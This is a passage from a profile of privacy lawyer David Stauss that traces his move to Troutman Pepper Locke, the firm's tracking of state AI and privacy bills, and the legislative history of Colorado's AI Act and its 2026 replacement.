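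Other lawyers also saw the bill as a retreat. In *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act* (2025), BCLP expected the bill to materially reduce the burden on businesses. McDermott Will & Emery noted in *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* that the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care. In the hiring example, the software company and the retailer would no longer have owed applicants that duty, though ordinary discrimination law would still have applied.

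Business groups still had objections at the Senate committee hearing on May 5. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while bankers and two national technology associations asked for amendments. The state AFL-CIO, a labor federation, was neutral. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness in favor. After the committee rejected another senator's amendment by 4 votes to 3, Rodriguez moved to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it. His motion passed 5 to 2, less than an hour after he had presented the bill.

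The next day House Democrats tried to delay the act by adding a new date to an unrelated bill, but this also failed, according to National Law Review. The legislature adjourned on May 7 with the 2024 act unchanged, and Byte Back AI's May 12 issue recounted these events for subscribers.

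## Troutman Pepper Locke, from July 2025 to the present

On July 31, 2025, while the future of the Colorado AI Act was still unsettled, Troutman Pepper Locke announced that Stauss had joined its Privacy and Cyber group as a partner. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Troutman Pepper Locke Adds Privacy and Cybersecurity Leader As Partner* says that he joined the Philadelphia office "virtually" and works from Denver.

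The firm's leaders gave several reasons for hiring him. Ronald Raether, who leads the group, praised his experience with state privacy and AI laws. James Koenig, its co-lead, cited his involvement in "drafting and passing key state privacy laws". Ashley Taylor, who co-leads the practice that deals with state attorneys general, said companies needed both kinds of expertise.

Taylor's reason is the most concrete. Attorneys general enforce most of the laws Stauss tracks, so a company that comes to him for advice may later need someone to defend it. Troutman Pepper Locke said he does such defense work himself and advertised his "contacts with regulators". Koenig describes Stauss as having a larger part in those laws than the documented evidence shows.

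The group has since used public records to learn how New Jersey enforces its privacy law. According to a post listed under Stauss's name at Regulatory Oversight, the firm's blog and podcast on state enforcement, Troutman asked the state's attorney general for "cure letters", which give a company a chance to fix a violation. The office released every letter whose recipient had resolved the problem. Other companies can learn from such letters what the state objects to before it brings a public case.

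He appears to have held the same role since he arrived. The firm's website still listed him in October 2026, and no known announcement of a move had appeared by early December.

### Husch Blackwell after he left

Husch Blackwell continued the Byte Back blog. In November 2026 the blog featured a post on two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, and its other recent posts covered telemarketing, defense contractors and Colorado's new AI rules. Stauss's old posts are still on the blog, which labels him "Former Attorney".

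The last edition of the paid newsletter, Byte Back AI, on his author page is dated July 21, 2025, ten days before Troutman announced his arrival. The page still lists him as a Husch Blackwell partner. It is not known whether his former colleagues continued the newsletter without him.

Husch Blackwell later hired Benjamin Perry, a partner in Nashville, to lead its privacy and cybersecurity practice with Erik Dullea. The firm's undated announcement does not mention Stauss.

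### Bill tracking at Troutman

Troutman publishes weekly updates on state privacy and AI bills on its Privacy + Cyber + AI blog. They resemble Byte Back's updates, but the AI updates are free, whereas Husch Blackwell charged for its AI newsletter. Troutman published separate privacy and AI posts for most of the 2026 session and combined them in May, when LexBlog (2026) carried the year's 18th update.

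The copies on LexBlog and JD Supra carry no personal byline, so they do not prove that Stauss wrote them. Regulatory Oversight's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026), a podcast that aired on May 5, is better evidence. Stauss said that his practice had tracked privacy bills for seven years and had added AI bills about three years ago. Both efforts began during his time at Byte Back, so he evidently sees the work at both firms as one project. His colleague Matt Berns thanked "Dave and his team" for the updates and said he didn't know how he would keep up without them.

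It is fair to credit Stauss with leading the work, but not with writing any particular update. According to his firm profile, JD Supra also named him a top author on AI in 2026. It had previously honored him for privacy and cybersecurity.

The AI updates cover bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies that develop or use AI. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), published on April 20, sorts them into ten categories:

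- high-risk or consequential decisions, such as those in lending or health care;
- chatbots;
- the use of AI to set prices;
- disclosures, such as labels on AI-generated content;
- provenance, meaning disclosures about the data used to train a system;
- employment;
- health care;
- personhood, mostly bills to deny AI any legal status as a person;
- "AI bills of rights", which combine several subjects;
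- frontier models, with bills that commonly affect only the largest technology companies.

The firm excludes bills on government use of AI, insurance, education, legal settings and legislative work groups. It also excludes bills on deepfakes, election interference, sexual material and the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Stauss said on the May podcast that he had narrowed the list to what companies "really need to be thinking about".

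On February 1, 2026, Troutman Pepper Locke was tracking 300 AI bills and 181 privacy bills, according to its *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). The AI bills included 62 on pricing, 51 on chatbots and 22 on health care. Of the privacy bills, 68 concerned consumer data privacy, including ten in New York and six that would amend Virginia's existing law.

These totals cannot show whether AI legislation is growing. Byte Back AI's *State AI Bill and Regulatory Tracking Plus Much More* (2025) counted over 400 bills in 2025, but its scope included elections. The later figure of 300 dates from a month into 2026 and includes about 130 bills carried over from 2025, so adding the two totals would count many bills twice. By spring, Stauss put the number at about 500, even with the narrower scope. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered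 years, so the two years' counts also cover different states.

The firm puts a bill that covers several subjects in only one category, so its count of 51 chatbot bills did not include Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would also regulate chatbots. Troutman Pepper Locke's separate *State Artificial Intelligence Law Tracker* covers laws and regulations in all 50 states but has no named author.

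The tracking also informed Stauss's view of President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. In February 2026 the firm saw no effect on the number of new bills. By May Stauss thought the order had discouraged bills on high-risk AI, which were scarce that year. The order may have contributed, but the trend began earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* reported that lawmakers were turning from broad laws like Colorado's to narrower disclosure rules.

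### What he has said about privacy and chatbots

Stauss has been most critical of state lawmakers on children's privacy. On October 1, 2025, he told Bloomberg Law that state children's privacy laws had "teetered out of control" over the previous two years (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). He said states had found common ground on consumer data privacy but not on children's data. He was speaking mainly about the difficulty for companies rather than whether the laws protect children.

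On December 30 he told Bloomberg Law that companies would be dealing with amendments to privacy laws "for the next decade". Troutman Pepper Locke's *Revised Privacy Laws Cast Wider Net for Corporate Compliance* (2025) also quotes him: "That's just going to be life with data privacy laws." Three weeks later New Jersey's governor signed a bill adding exemptions to the state's privacy law.

In February 2026, Stauss discussed bills on location data with Bloomberg Law. He said a ban on selling the data would leave most companies "fine", but a ban on processing it would cause wider problems, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority* (2026).

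On the May podcast he spoke at length about companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or romantic partner. He was sympathetic to laws that make a chatbot remind children it is not real and that require a plan for users who mention suicide. He said that a year earlier he hadn't known what a companion chatbot was. That was probably an exaggeration, since his newsletter had summarized a New York bill about them in March 2025.

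Stauss was concerned about how legislators define these products. Oregon's law covers a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a conversation on personal matters. He argued that an ordinary customer service chatbot might do all of this, and the law exempts it only if a company uses it "solely" for customer service. Because people can sue for statutory damages (sums fixed by law), he warned clients about opportunistic lawsuits.

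He also called trying to follow every bill "a fool's errand in some regards", although he spends nights and weekends doing it. He advises companies to start from their own uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, and to rate the risks of each. They can then add protections such as consumer notices and contracts that stop a supplier from training its AI on their data. He hoped this would deal with 95 percent of the problem and leave less to redo whenever a state passed a new law.

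### The end of the Colorado AI Act

On August 13, 2025, with a special legislative session approaching, Stauss told the IAPP that the Colorado AI Act's main critics had first called it "incredibly business-friendly". He said start-ups and venture capitalists then objected "almost immediately" that it would hurt innovation. His comments appear in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado AI Act Faces Potential Changes in Special Legislative Session* (2025).

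Stauss's account simplifies the sequence, since Governor Jared Polis had already raised concerns about innovation when he signed the act. But the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later confirmed part of the account. He said he had consulted the technology industry extensively but had not worked enough with small start-ups, and that venture capitalists had joined the fight more recently.

Stauss also attributed the failure of that spring's amendment, SB 318, to a disagreement between developers and the companies using their systems over who should be responsible for how a model was used after its release. He expected consumer advocates to accept some compromises, including a weaker duty of care and the loss of both the right to appeal and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general.

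At the special session, Rodriguez tried to cut the act down to disclosures and a right to correct data. Legislators agreed only to delay it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and Governor Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Government Technology (2025). Polis then brought in a facilitator for weekly talks among interested groups.

Rodriguez described those talks in Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a podcast with Stauss and Taylor that aired on January 8. They recorded it some weeks earlier, when Trump was still considering his executive order. Rodriguez defended the act as a modest demand on companies, saying "it's really asking them to try."

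They also discussed the multistate AI group that Stauss's firms say he belonged to. Rodriguez said about 30 legislators still met every two weeks, now with moderators from Princeton. Stauss called the group a "great forum" where industry and civil society could educate lawmakers, but neither man said what Stauss had done in it.

On the podcast, Stauss was more open about his own views than he had been at Husch Blackwell. He argued for "thoughtful regulation" of specific AI uses that cause concrete harm, such as children's AI companions. He also warned that waiting too long to regulate could hurt business. He said data brokers had gone largely unregulated for years, and the rules that finally came would probably drive many of them out of business. His position would suit many of his clients, who need predictable rules, but it also conflicts with the argument that states should leave AI alone.

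### What replaced the act

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law's main duties begin on January 1, 2027.

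In the earlier example, a Denver retailer used a software company's program to score job applications. Under the new law, the two companies no longer have to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination or report it to the attorney general. The retailer no longer needs a risk management program or impact assessments. The new law also drops the general rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI.

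The software company must still tell the retailer about the program's intended uses, training data and limitations. The retailer must still tell applicants that it uses the program. If the retailer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the program's role in the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the retailer must provide if commercially reasonable.

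Both companies must keep records for at least three years. Until 2030, the attorney general must give them 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law has no exemption for small businesses, so a small shop using the program would have the same duties.

The law also addresses the dispute that Stauss had blamed for the failure of SB 318. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the new law sets out how to divide fault between the software company and the retailer. The software company may avoid liability if the retailer used the program in a way its maker did not intend.

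*Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (Duball, 2026) quoted Stauss the day before Polis signed the bill. Stauss said the bill "removes many of the hallmarks" of the original act and leaves consumers "limited rights in narrow circumstances". His predictions from the previous August were fairly accurate. The bill removed the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general, though it kept a limited form of appeal.

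Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association, had served on the governor's working group that helped write the bill. She told Duball that it was "meaningful progress" and more workable for start-ups and small businesses. Rodriguez told Colorado Public Radio that he had "whittled" the bill down and was "not happy with that".

The privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of the safety and testing requirements. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also criticized the exemptions for many industries likely to use these systems and noted that people cannot sue over violations of the new law. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, doubted that notices would give much protection. But he told Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) that the information that companies disclose could eventually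 help hold them accountable.

EPIC's objection about testing is the strongest. A rejected applicant may learn that a program scored her application, but the law no longer requires anyone to check whether the program scores older applicants unfairly. Discrimination law still applies, though she would have to find evidence of the bias herself. The business groups have a fair point about cost, especially now that the law also covers small companies.

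The law applies only when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision, and Stauss told Duball that the attorney general's definition of that phrase would be significant in determining the law's scope. If the retailer's program only sorts applications for a manager to read, for example, its maker might argue that the law doesn't apply. Cody Barela, another Denver lawyer, raised a similar possibility with Bloomberg Government.

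The attorney general's office published draft rules on August 11, 2026. After receiving more than sixty comments, it issued a revised draft on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to Moore & Van Allen (2026).
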